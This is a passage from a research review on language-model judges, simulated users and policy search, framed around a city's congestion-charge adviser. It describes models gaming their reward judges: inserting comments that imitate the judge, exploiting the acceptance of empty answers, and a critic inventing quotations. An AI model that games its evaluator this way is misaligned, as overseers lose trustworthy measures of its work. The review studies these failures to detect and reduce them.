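*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language-model judges from seven model families on three sets of 1,000 questions about how sentences relate, such as whether one follows from another. Each question had been labelled by 100 people. By the same formula used for reward-model ensembles, the nine judges were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent ones. On the hardest set, their majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas nine equally skilled judges with independent errors would have been right about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of the questions.

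The best single judge matched the panel on one set and beat it on the other two, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. This is of limited use because finding the best judge requires human answers. Better weighting of the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when the weighting method was given the correct answers.

Stronger models share more of their errors as judges too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*) compared GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, on pairs of responses where the better one was known. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Together, they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

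The correlation between these top models and small open ones was only 0.07. Adding five small judges to a panel of six top ones doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel still voted correctly less often (91.5%) than the three strongest judges alone (93.3%). On a second dataset, about safety, the same three judges were each right only 71% of the time, and the mixed panel did better than the three together, 71.3% to 68.0%. Judging new policies is probably more like the second case, because no model is very good at it. Cheap, unrelated judges could therefore be worth adding to a city's panel even if each is mediocre.

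Hossain and colleagues found that when a smaller group within a panel shares a weakness, majority decisions can become less reliable even as the average correlation falls.

### Committing to an answer first

The judges in Zhou's self-play experiment read a finished solution and decided whether it looked right. Telling a judge to solve the problem itself hardly helped while the solution was in view, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When Zhou required it to write down its own final answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2% of them, although it could still see the solution.

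A judge that has committed to its own answer accepts a wrong one only if it has made the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate cannot exceed its error rate. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems when acting as judge, which limits false acceptance to about 7%. The judge that worked through the problem while reading the solution accepted wrong answers ten times as often, so its working must have relied on the solution.

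The remedy also remained reliable when used as a training reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. The model's accuracy did not improve, because a reliable reward alone is not enough to teach a model to solve problems it can't solve.

The test was favourable, though, because the same Qwen model got about 20% of the problems right as writer, without reasoning, and 93% as judge. A city's adviser and its reviewer would be much closer in ability, and Zhou notes that strongly correlated errors would weaken the protection. In the coding task, a 1.7B judge whose own programs were mostly faulty did slightly worse when it committed first.

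Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, studies a case where the judge can't do the task. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote twelve rounds of eight programs, and each round built on the two that had scored best. Half of each program's score came from tests visible to the search and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8.

One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored highly while failing hidden tests. The faulty programs merged the interval from 1 to 2 with the one from 3 to 4, even though the two do not touch. The judge's explanation identified the faulty line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. With a judge that committed first, the number of high-scoring programs that failed hidden tests fell to zero in both runs.

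On the other task, reading durations written as text, committing first raised the number of overrated programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own program was wrong, and in one run the candidates ended up with the same score as it did on the hidden tests.

Gozel suggests testing a judge before relying on it, by having it solve the tasks a few times and scoring its solutions against checks it never sees. The test cost pennies. Opus solved the interval task once in three tries, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time. Haiku was also much harder to exploit on that task under ordinary judging, overrating 4 of 96 programs. Opus's one success in three also suggests that the perfect result above involved some luck, since committing to a solution first could have locked in a faulty one.

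Few developers use commit-first judging. Gozel examined the ready-made judge prompts in eight popular evaluation toolkits and found that none of the 24 that could have used it did. Nine instructed the judge to reason with the candidate in view, and all nine contain the same typing error, which shows that they derive from one prompt. Judges with nothing else in common can evidently have instructions that come from the same source.

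A congestion charge has no single correct design, so a reviewer that first designed its own ideal charge and accepted only similar drafts would reject good ones. Gozel sets subjective tasks aside because it is unclear what committing in advance would mean for them. Zhou leaves open-ended work to future research, but suggests that a judge might commit to written criteria or to tests that a program can run.

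For policy, the nearest equivalent is probably a forecast. The city would show the reviewer only the terms of the charge, without the adviser's argument or the simulated score. The reviewer would estimate how many car trips the charge would remove, how much money it would raise and what share of night-shift workers would pay it. A program would then compare these estimates with the adviser's and flag any difference above a limit set in advance. To check the reviewer's accuracy, the city could first have it predict the effects of past fare and parking changes whose results were never published.

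Such a procedure would prevent an adviser from winning approval by arguing well, but it would do nothing about an error that both models make.

### When a judge misjudges a whole category

Some of a judge's errors affect only the cases it judged, and others spread beyond them. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, separated the two kinds in 814 training runs that taught Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". A model earned one point for an answer the judge accepted, half a point for "I don't know", and nothing for an answer the judge rejected.

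A judge's errors about single answers hardly spread to new questions. On the training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. Correct verdicts hardly spread either. Training with the answer key, or with a much stronger judge, corrected only about one extra answer in a hundred on new questions.

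The judges also gave lower scores to answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. Before training, Llama named 187 of these capitals correctly. The 750 training questions included 12 of this kind that Llama answered correctly, and a strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. For example, the judge gave a 96% probability that Rome was the capital of the Roman Republic, but at this setting it accepted only answers it rated above 98%. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 capitals, none of which had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked that phrase, Llama gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused.

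To check that the twelve verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts for all the training questions and edited only those twelve. This time the judge was less strict and accepted as many answers as the answer key would. With all twelve answers accepted, Llama refused 5% of questions about unseen capitals, and with all twelve rejected it refused 90%. It refused 6% to 8% of questions overall in both cases, so a developer tracking only the overall rate would have missed the difference.

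Training also amplified one judge's bias against answers about former states. The judge, built on the open model OLMo, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training with that judge, Llama refused to answer 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

A panel of judges did not prevent any of this. Five judges voting by majority at the strict setting rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the models trained on their vote refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. The judges came from different developers but mostly rejected the same correct answers.

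These results seem to conflict with Zhou's, where a judge's errors carried over to new problems. Zhou's model probably learned a general type of error. The judge had accepted tidy solutions with bad arithmetic, a pattern that fits any maths problem, whereas the wrong name of a capital fits only one question. Yue and Vance found something similar with length. In all eight of their runs, training with a judge that rewarded long answers led to longer answers to new questions. They also used a KL penalty to keep their models close to the starting point, and without it a large share of answers to new questions changed.

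A small, exact experiment shows how a checker's errors can spread to the model it trains. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. They varied only how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the network's answers that the checker would reward were wrong. After training, the figure was 2.5% when each problem had a different accepted wrong answer and 16% when all the problems shared one.

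All the problems shared the network's weights, so accepting an answer on one problem made it more likely on all of them, and rejecting it made it less likely. When each problem had its own copy of the weights, the pattern disappeared.

The rise from 13% to 16% is within the noise, and even narrow errors grew at the fastest training speeds, so the firm result is the contrast between narrow and widespread errors. This contrast matters for repairing the checker, because two repairs that removed equally many errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart, depending on whether they removed the mistakes the network tended to repeat.

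The most worrying errors in a simulated population are therefore those that affect a whole kind of policy. If simulated residents dislike one draft because of its name, training on their verdicts will probably do little lasting harm. But if they reject a dozen sound road charges, as Stockholm's real residents might have in 2005, the adviser could stop proposing road charges to every city that uses it, even though it could still design a good one on request. Adding more simulated residents, including ones from other companies' models, would not help if they all dislike road charges.

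Before training an adviser on simulated approval, a developer could sort the simulated residents' verdicts by kind of policy and look for kinds they mostly reject. After training, the developer could check which kinds the adviser has stopped proposing. An adviser that only searches, without any change to its weights, does not carry a blind spot into the next city, though the simulated residents still do.

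Yue and Vance also tried training without a judge, rewarding a model for giving the answer that most of its own attempts before training agreed on. This matched the answer key to within 0.2 points on average and lost only about one in ten of the capitals. The same method would keep an adviser from inheriting the residents' blind spots but would leave its own unchanged. The study covers only short factual answers, not open-ended writing. In one attempt with a different refusal task, the judges' rejections did not cluster by category.

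### Judge quality or the gap between judge and writer

A city worried about exploitation could buy a better simulator or use a weaker adviser. A weaker adviser makes sense only if the capability gap between the judge and the model it trains determines how quickly exploitation develops, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined. The trained model began to insert comments written to look like the judge's own, and by 60% of the way through training almost every solution contained them. When the researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fifty words, the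 model began exploiting it sooner. Kenton and colleagues argue that the problem worsens when the judge is weaker than the model it trains. But weakening the judge in this way both lowers its quality and widens the gap between it and the model, so the result doesn't show which of the two is responsible.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by pairing two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with eight judges in twelve combinations. In one planned comparison, the 0.5B model was trained against a 3B judge and the 1.5B model against a 7B judge. The 3B judge had the larger advantage over the model it was judging, so if the gap determines how quickly a judge is hacked, the 3B judge should have taken longer to hack. But the 0.5B model hacked it after roughly 26 training steps, while the 1.5B model took roughly 90 to hack the 7B judge.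 A second planned comparison gave a result in the same direction.

Across the twelve pairings, the final depth of exploitation was lower when the judge started out better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a correlation of −0.69. The correlation with the gap was −0.30, and its margin of error included zero. As Wang acknowledges, twelve pairings are too few to separate the explanations formally. Only one judge was smaller than the model it trained, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did, so the pairings barely tested the case that most worries Kenton and colleagues.

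Wang's results also complicate the idea that a judge is easier to exploit when it shares a lineage with the model being trained. Both trained models were Qwens, yet among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the Qwen judge was exploited least. The 0.5B model ended up exploiting 37% of the available room for error with the Qwen judge, 67% with Llama and 85% with OLMo. Qwen was also the most accurate of the three judges at the start, which may have outweighed any harm from shared lineage.

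*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) adds evidence from creative writing, where a 4B Qwen model learned to write stories from the preferences of Qwen judges of different sizes. Among judges that gave only a verdict, larger ones produced better writers, even when the judges being compared were all larger than the writer. A judge being weaker than the model it trains is therefore probably not the only risk.

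A more accurate judge does not always train a better model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, judges trained to reason before deciding were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories than judges that gave only a verdict, but they trained worse story-writing models in seven of eight matched comparisons. With 4B judges, the model trained by the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and fell to 501 by the end, while the model trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at 961. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained. A larger Qwen model supplied the ratings, so the result may not hold for human readers.

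On balance, the evidence better supports the judge's own quality as the explanation for how far exploitation goes. What determines its speed is still unclear, and all of these trained models are far smaller than an adviser of late 2026 would be.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, may explain why neither account fully fits. They studied judges that sometimes accept empty answers to maths problems, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". Before training, they measured how often the model produced each of 14 patterns and how often the judge accepted it, and multiplied the two rates. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern with the highest product was the first to take over. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted this pattern in 6 runs, and the model's production rate alone did so in 2.

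A judge's flaw thus does little harm until the model being trained starts to produce answers that exploit it. The untouched model produced any of these patterns only 19 times in about 175,000 answers, and it never exploited the judge in runs without help. The researchers had to plant the patterns during an earlier round of training, which served the same role as shared lineage in the worked model.

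Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where correct answers were rare, so an empty answer that the judge accepted earned much more credit. After one pattern took over, it was sometimes replaced by another that the judge accepted even more readily. The adviser's habits therefore help determine which flaw it finds early in a search, but the simulator's worst flaw may matter more in a longer search.

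Lyu and colleagues needed only about 4,000 sample answers to find the patterns that mattered. A city could sort a few thousand of its adviser's unoptimized drafts by kind and have real residents rate a few of each. The kinds to fix first are those that come up often and that the simulation overrates.

### A critic with the opposite reward

Kenton and colleagues also tested a remedy that uses no outside model. The model that wrote the solutions acted as its own critic, and in that role it received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge read both the solution and the critique before deciding. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the answer key. More importantly, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak, which matters when nobody can measure accuracy to decide when to stop training.

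The critic and the writer had identical weights, so a model can find some of its own errors when it is rewarded for finding them. This is more promising than asking an adviser to reconsider its recommendation, but the setup needed careful limits. When critiques had no word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments. With the handicapped judge, the critic began inventing quotations, and the judge often accepted them.

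A judge can verify the answer to a maths problem, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect where there is no such check. In a debate over whether residents will welcome a weekly dividend, an opponent rewarded for disagreeing would at least raise the possibility that they won't. But unless someone gave the judge evidence from real residents, it would have to decide using the beliefs about dividends it already had.

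## Policies tuned in simulation and tested on real people

Researchers can use data from real people to build the simulated people before searching for a policy, and can have real people try the policy afterwards. The clearest success so far did both. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had a neural network design a rule for dividing money, tuned the rule to win simulated players' votes, and then had real people vote on it.

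### A sharing rule that won real votes

Four people play a ten-round game. In each round, one "head" player receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. Everyone decides privately how many coins to put into a common fund, the fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players. If the rule pays people who put nothing in, players stop contributing. If it takes too much from the head player, who has the most to give, that player stops contributing.

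1. Koster and colleagues collected about 4,000 recordings of people playing under various rules. They trained networks to imitate how a player's contributions change from round to round.
2. A formula turned each virtual player's results into a vote. In pilot games, real votes had depended most on how much a rule paid people relative to the coins they started with, so virtual players tended to vote for the rule that paid them more on that measure.
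3. Another network, the designer, saw the current round's coins and contributions and divided the fund. It learned to win virtual votes against a strong rival rule over 10,000 updates of 1,024 simulated games each, or about ten million games.
4. New people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, then voted for the one they wanted to play again for money. Their games joined the data for the virtual players, and the cycle repeated.

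The table gives the real votes on the final rule.

| Rival | How it divides the fund | Votes | Share for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | The same amount to everyone | 776 | 66% |
| Own money back | 1.6 times what each player put in | 740 | 61% |
| Relative effort | By the fraction of their coins that players put in | 1,744 | 55% |
| Rule tuned on "rational" players | Mostly to the three poorer players, if coins are unequal | 736 | 57% |
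| Human referees | As 61 former players chose, after an hour's training and with pay for each vote won | 244 | 62% |

The learned rule is close to relative effort, but it pays almost nothing to anyone who puts in less than about half their coins. It won 64.5% of the votes against relative effort when all four players started with the same number of coins. When their starting coins were most unequal, it won 47.4%, which is not reliably different from an even split.

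The rule tuned on rational players is the most useful comparison for a city, because only the simulated players differed. These players had learned, without any human data, to earn as much as they could. The same search then produced a rule that neglected the head player and paid the other three, who hold three quarters of the votes. Real head players soon stopped contributing, and the poorer players ended up worse off too. The two learned rules did about equally well when everyone started with the same number of coins, so the missing human data mattered only when players started with unequal amounts.

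The designer was also unlikely to share the virtual players' errors before the search began. It started as an untrained network that had learned nothing about fairness or taxes, and it had no memory of earlier rounds. In the worked model's terms, L was about 1, because only the search drew the designer towards rules that the virtual players overrated. The score also depended less on a model's opinion than the satisfaction verdicts in the LLM Economist did, since payouts follow from the rules of the game. The search could still have exploited errors in the virtual players, which had to extrapolate to rules that no recorded person had faced. Several rounds of checks on real players presumably limited this.

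Beating a rival doesn't show how much the virtual players overrated the winning rule, and a city would want to know that before making promises. The game is also unusually easy to simulate because it takes less than half an hour, players have at most eleven choices in a round, and everyone experiences both rules before voting. Stockholm's residents, by contrast, could judge their charge from experience only once the trial had begun. Koster and colleagues add that majority voting can let most people exploit the rest, and that people might have voted differently had they known whether a person or a machine was dividing the money. They present the method as research, not as a way to govern.

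*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by several of the same researchers, describes a circular problem. The designer needs realistic virtual players to find a good rule, but virtual players learn from people who played under some other rule. In a follow-up study, researchers started with a random rule, had people play and vote, trained networks to imitate them, tuned a new rule on the imitations, and tested that rule on new people. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules that people had devised. Each search started from a rule that people had just experienced, so the new rule didn't have to move as far from it before the next test.

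Tacchetti and colleagues point out that imitation misses sudden shifts in a whole group's behavior, such as the jump in telephone adoption once enough people owned telephones. More cycles may not fix this. A congestion charge could cause such a shift if bus companies added routes once enough drivers had switched to buses. People may also try to influence the rule if they know their behavior will train it.

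### Strong search without shared lineage

*Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) used a reinforcement-learning algorithm to search for policies in a hand-built model of an economy with households, firms, a central bank and a government. The algorithm and the model shared no training data, so the algorithm could not have picked up the model's mistakes that way. Small changes to the model still noticeably reduced the effect of the policies it found.

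Strong search can therefore do damage even without shared lineage, as the worked model implies, so using an unrelated adviser would remove only the damage that shared lineage adds.

Agrawal and colleagues reduced the problem with adversarial training, in which an opponent disturbs the simulation while the policy is learning, so that the policy must also work under bad conditions. They tried several versions, and the resulting policies performed better under both the kinds of disturbance used in training and kinds that were not. For a congestion charge, the opponent could vary how many drivers switch to buses and how strongly residents resent a high fee. The search would then tend to select a charge that works tolerably in all these cases over one that works very well in only one.

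The experiment was run entirely in simulation, so it shows that the policies were brittle but not how much they would lose in practice. An opponent can also disturb only what the simulation contains. The AI Economist's workers could not hide income, for example, and varying their other settings would not have changed that. If a language model chose the disturbances, it might leave alone the assumptions it shares with the adviser. A model that assumes dividends are popular is unlikely to simulate a city that dislikes them.

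### Assistants trained on simulated users

Koster and colleagues compared two kinds of simulated player in a small game. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, made a similar comparison using language models in open-ended conversation. They trained copies of one assistant, changing only the simulated user, and then had 283 people try them.

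Both main simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. One was only prompted to act as a human user with a given goal. The other was trained on what real people typed in about 269,000 conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. The assistant was a smaller Qwen2.5 model. Two other language models scored every conversation, so the simulated users affected the conversations the assistant practiced on but did not assign the rewards.

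In the human test, Suh and colleagues randomly assigned each person a type of writing, such as a blog post, and the person picked a topic from a list. For at least five turns, the person saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one. The table shows those choices beside the assistants' scores in simulation, out of 100.

| Tested with | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-playing user | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
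|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned user, from later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| Real people: how often they preferred it to the untrained assistant | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

A developer who tested only with the role-playing simulated user would have seen no real difference between the assistant trained with that user and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulated user. Real people who compared the two directly chose the one trained with the fine-tuned user 57.3% of the time. Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that user and by 12 points with the fine-tuned one, but people had no preference between that assistant and the untrained one.

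Better role-play helped somewhat. On a benchmark of real users' requests, the assistant trained with the simplest role-playing user beat the untrained one 55% of the time. This win rate rose to 60% when each simulated conversation opened with a real person's message, and to 61% when the simulator also received a persona, such as an impatient user. A stronger role-playing model made no significant difference. Training with a fine-tuned user gave a win rate of 68%, and a larger fine-tuned model raised it to 75%. A city that builds simulated residents from persona prompts might therefore gain little by using a stronger model, and more by collecting residents' own words.

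Suh and colleagues did not test whether longer training widens the gap between simulated and real approval, since they kept only one version of each assistant, from the point where its reward levelled off after roughly 100,000 simulated conversations. The gap did widen as conversations got longer. With the fine-tuned simulated user, scores fell in later turns, and they fell faster for an assistant that had trained with a role-playing user. In the human test, the advantage of training with the fine-tuned user also tended to grow from turn to turn.

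Human data explains the difference between the two simulators, since both came from the assistant's own model family. That is encouraging for a city that can't avoid using related models. But Suh and colleagues warn that an assistant changes as it trains and may steer conversations into situations where even the fine-tuned user is unrealistic. They suggest starting from a real conversation and simulating only a few turns, or collecting new human data and retraining the simulator. The first remedy would suit a consultation, where the city would start from what a resident actually wrote about the current draft and simulate only the response to the next change.

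### Simulated users who are too easy to please

The simulated users in Suh and colleagues' study did not rate the assistants, but the city's simulated residents rate every draft. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models stand in for people at both using an assistant and rating it. They used a standard test in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and shop customers, normally played by a language model. They compared 451 people with 31 language models, all playing the customers in the same 165 tasks with the same agent.

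Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator from 0 to 100 by averaging six measures. Four cover the customers' style, how they give information, how they ask for clarification and how they react to the agent's mistakes. The other two are whether the agent succeeds as often as it does with people and whether the customers' ratings match people's. Groups of real people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

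The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information early and, when the agent made a mistake, tended to change course without complaint. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people, though the gap varied a good deal. When Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o as the customer differed from its rate with people by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with about 8 between two groups of people.

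The ratings were much less accurate. Even the simulator closest to people had an average error of about 22% of the rating scale, while the average difference between groups of people was under 3%. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and its overall quality by 18%.

Adding the same bonus to every draft's rating would not change which draft wins, but residents who are pleased with nearly everything make the drafts harder to tell apart, as the GPT-5-mini agents did when they rated Canada's AI strategy. Patient residents also leave problems unreported, and the adviser revises in response to complaints. A more patient version of the night-shift nurse would arrange a lift with a colleague instead of complaining, and the adviser would never learn that there is no 5 a.m. bus.

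More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically, except within OpenAI's GPT series. The study's simulators, which include GPT-5.1, are older than the best models of late 2026, but this result gives little reason to expect that newer models alone will fix the problem.

Four of the simulators had special training to imitate people, and they also did poorly. One of them, UserLM-8B, scored only 62.0, even though it learned from the same collection of chatbot conversations that Suh and colleagues used. Suh and colleagues had expected trouble, because a model trained on open-ended chats has seen few people pursuing a refund under strict rules and struggles with the long instructions that such a task requires. UserLM-8B is also smaller than most of the other simulators. Human data seem to help when they come from the situation being simulated. Transcripts of past hearings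 on parking fees would probably improve a simulation of a road charge more than a much larger collection of general conversation would.

### Combining a wrong simulator with real trials

A city can still use a flawed simulation without fully trusting it. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies an operator whose simulator was accurate for past data but has since gone out of date. In the paper's example, a shop orders the quantity its simulator recommends and sells out, so it does not learn whether a larger order would also have sold out.

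Refitting the simulator on the latest sales may not help. If the estimate for each order size depends only on that size's own sales, an untried size keeps its old estimate forever. Parikh and colleagues show how costly this can be. In their example the untried action improves by D in every period in which the operator sticks with the current one, and overtakes it after T₀ periods. By period T, the operator has lost at least about

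D × ((T − T₀) / 2)²

compared with the best fixed plan, however often it refits. If D is 1, the loss is about 16 eight periods after the overtaking point and about 64 after sixteen.

To limit losses from trials, the operator can use the simulator before each one to estimate how much it would lose compared with the current policy, and set a cap on the total. With a cap of zero, the operator always follows the recommended policy, with or without refitting. With no cap, it can try any action anywhere, which Parikh and colleagues call exploration. Experiments fall between these two cases and assign other actions at random to some of the units for a period fixed in advance.

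Any cap on losses also limits what the operator can learn. Suppose each trial of an action causes a loss of at least p if the world hasn't changed, and the cap is C at each of k reviews. Then the chance of detecting a hidden change can exceed the chance of a false alarm by at most k × C / p. An operator who can't tolerate even one failed trial will rarely notice that anything has changed.

Parikh and colleagues compared these approaches on 999 simulated vending machines over 1,024 days.

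- When stocking the wrong amount was cheap, no approach beat the original policy by more than about 3%.
- When mistakes were expensive and demand changed at few machines, refitting was enough. It gained 12% to 18% in most cases where existing sales did not reveal the change, while exploration did worse than the original policy.
- When mistakes were expensive and demand changed at most machines, experiments did best in most cases. Where the change in the most affected zones was hidden, their median gain was 72%, against 51% for refitting and 35% to 50% for exploration.
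- When mistakes were expensive and nothing had changed, experiments cost about 2%, except where they were set up for the slowest changes. Exploration cost between 16% and 96%.

The simulator was useful for deciding whether to run an experiment and estimating its cost, but not for choosing which experiment to run, since trials picked at random did about as well where it mattered. This result helps a city worried about blind spots, because a random choice can't favor the policies that the adviser and the simulated residents both overrate.

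Several assumptions are too optimistic for a congestion charge. The "real" vending machines are simulated. The simulator starts out matching past data exactly, whereas simulated residents may never have responded to road charges as real people do. The theory also requires that one unit's action doesn't affect another, but a driver who avoids the charge leaves more room on the road for everyone else. The same flawed simulator also estimates the loss from a trial. Parikh and colleagues show that the expected real loss can exceed the cap by an amount that grows with the simulator's errors. If simulated residents love a weekly dividend, the estimated loss from trying it will be small.

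With those warnings in mind, the city can adapt the approach and use simulation to discard drafts that fail for obvious reasons, estimate the cost of a trial from several sets of simulated residents, and help decide whether the trial is worth that cost. It should use real trials for choices where a mistake would be expensive and affect many people. The city could test two or three versions picked at random from a shortlist, plus one that the adviser dropped early, since that is the only way to find a policy the simulation underrates. Because drivers affect one another, it would be better to alternate versions of the charge by month across the whole zone than to give neighboring streets different fees.

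The results should then change the simulation as well as the choice of charge. Parikh and colleagues gave each observation from a trial eight times the weight of an ordinary one, so that a short experiment could overturn a long-standing estimate. If a trial contradicts a city's simulated residents, the city should go further and doubt the scores of similar drafts too, because the error probably affects a whole kind of policy. Correcting only the tested draft would lead the next search to the most similar untested one. The next search could instead start from the best charge that people have tried, as in the repeated cycles that Tacchetti and colleagues describe. A final trial whose data the adviser has not seen would give a fair estimate of how well the winner works.

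### Adding shared lineage to these designs

Each study would need a different change before it could measure the effect of shared lineage. The table lists them.

| Study | Searcher and simulated people now | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Koster and colleagues | Unrelated: an untrained network and imitations of real players | Language models that propose rules, with virtual players run by the same model or by another developer's, and real votes on the winners of short and long searches |
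| Agrawal and colleagues | Unrelated: a learning algorithm and a hand-built economy | Language-model planners, with households run by the planner's own model or another, and measured human responses for the final scoring |
| Suh and colleagues | One model family throughout | Assistants and simulated users from two families in every combination, with versions saved well past the point where the reward levels off |
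| Zhou and colleagues | One agent facing 31 simulators, with no search | Several agents, to see whether simulators from an agent's own family inflate its success more, and then agents tuned on each simulator |
| Parikh and colleagues | One simulator, which also helps choose the trials | Related and unrelated advisers that choose trials, compared with random choice on how many hidden errors they uncover |

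Suh and colleagues are closest to having what a two-by-two comparison needs. They have already fine-tuned a simulated user from Meta's Llama 3, though none of their 16 main training runs used it. Each of those runs took about three days on eight graphics processors. If they added Llama assistants and used one kind of training data throughout, the comparison would take four runs. They would also need to test versions from early and late in each run on people.

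For the sharing game, the main difficulty is the number of voters. The smallest useful version has four groups, one for each combination of related or unrelated virtual players and a short or long search, and each group's winning rule faces the same rival. With 740 real votes per group, about as many as in two of the original comparisons, the experiment needs 2,960 players and would cost at most about £24,000, at up to £8 each. Testing whether a longer search does more harm when the models are related means comparing one difference with another. The margin of error on that comparison would be about 7 percentage points, and wider if people in the same game tend to vote alike. Narrowing it to 3 points would take roughly 17,000 players and up to £140,000.
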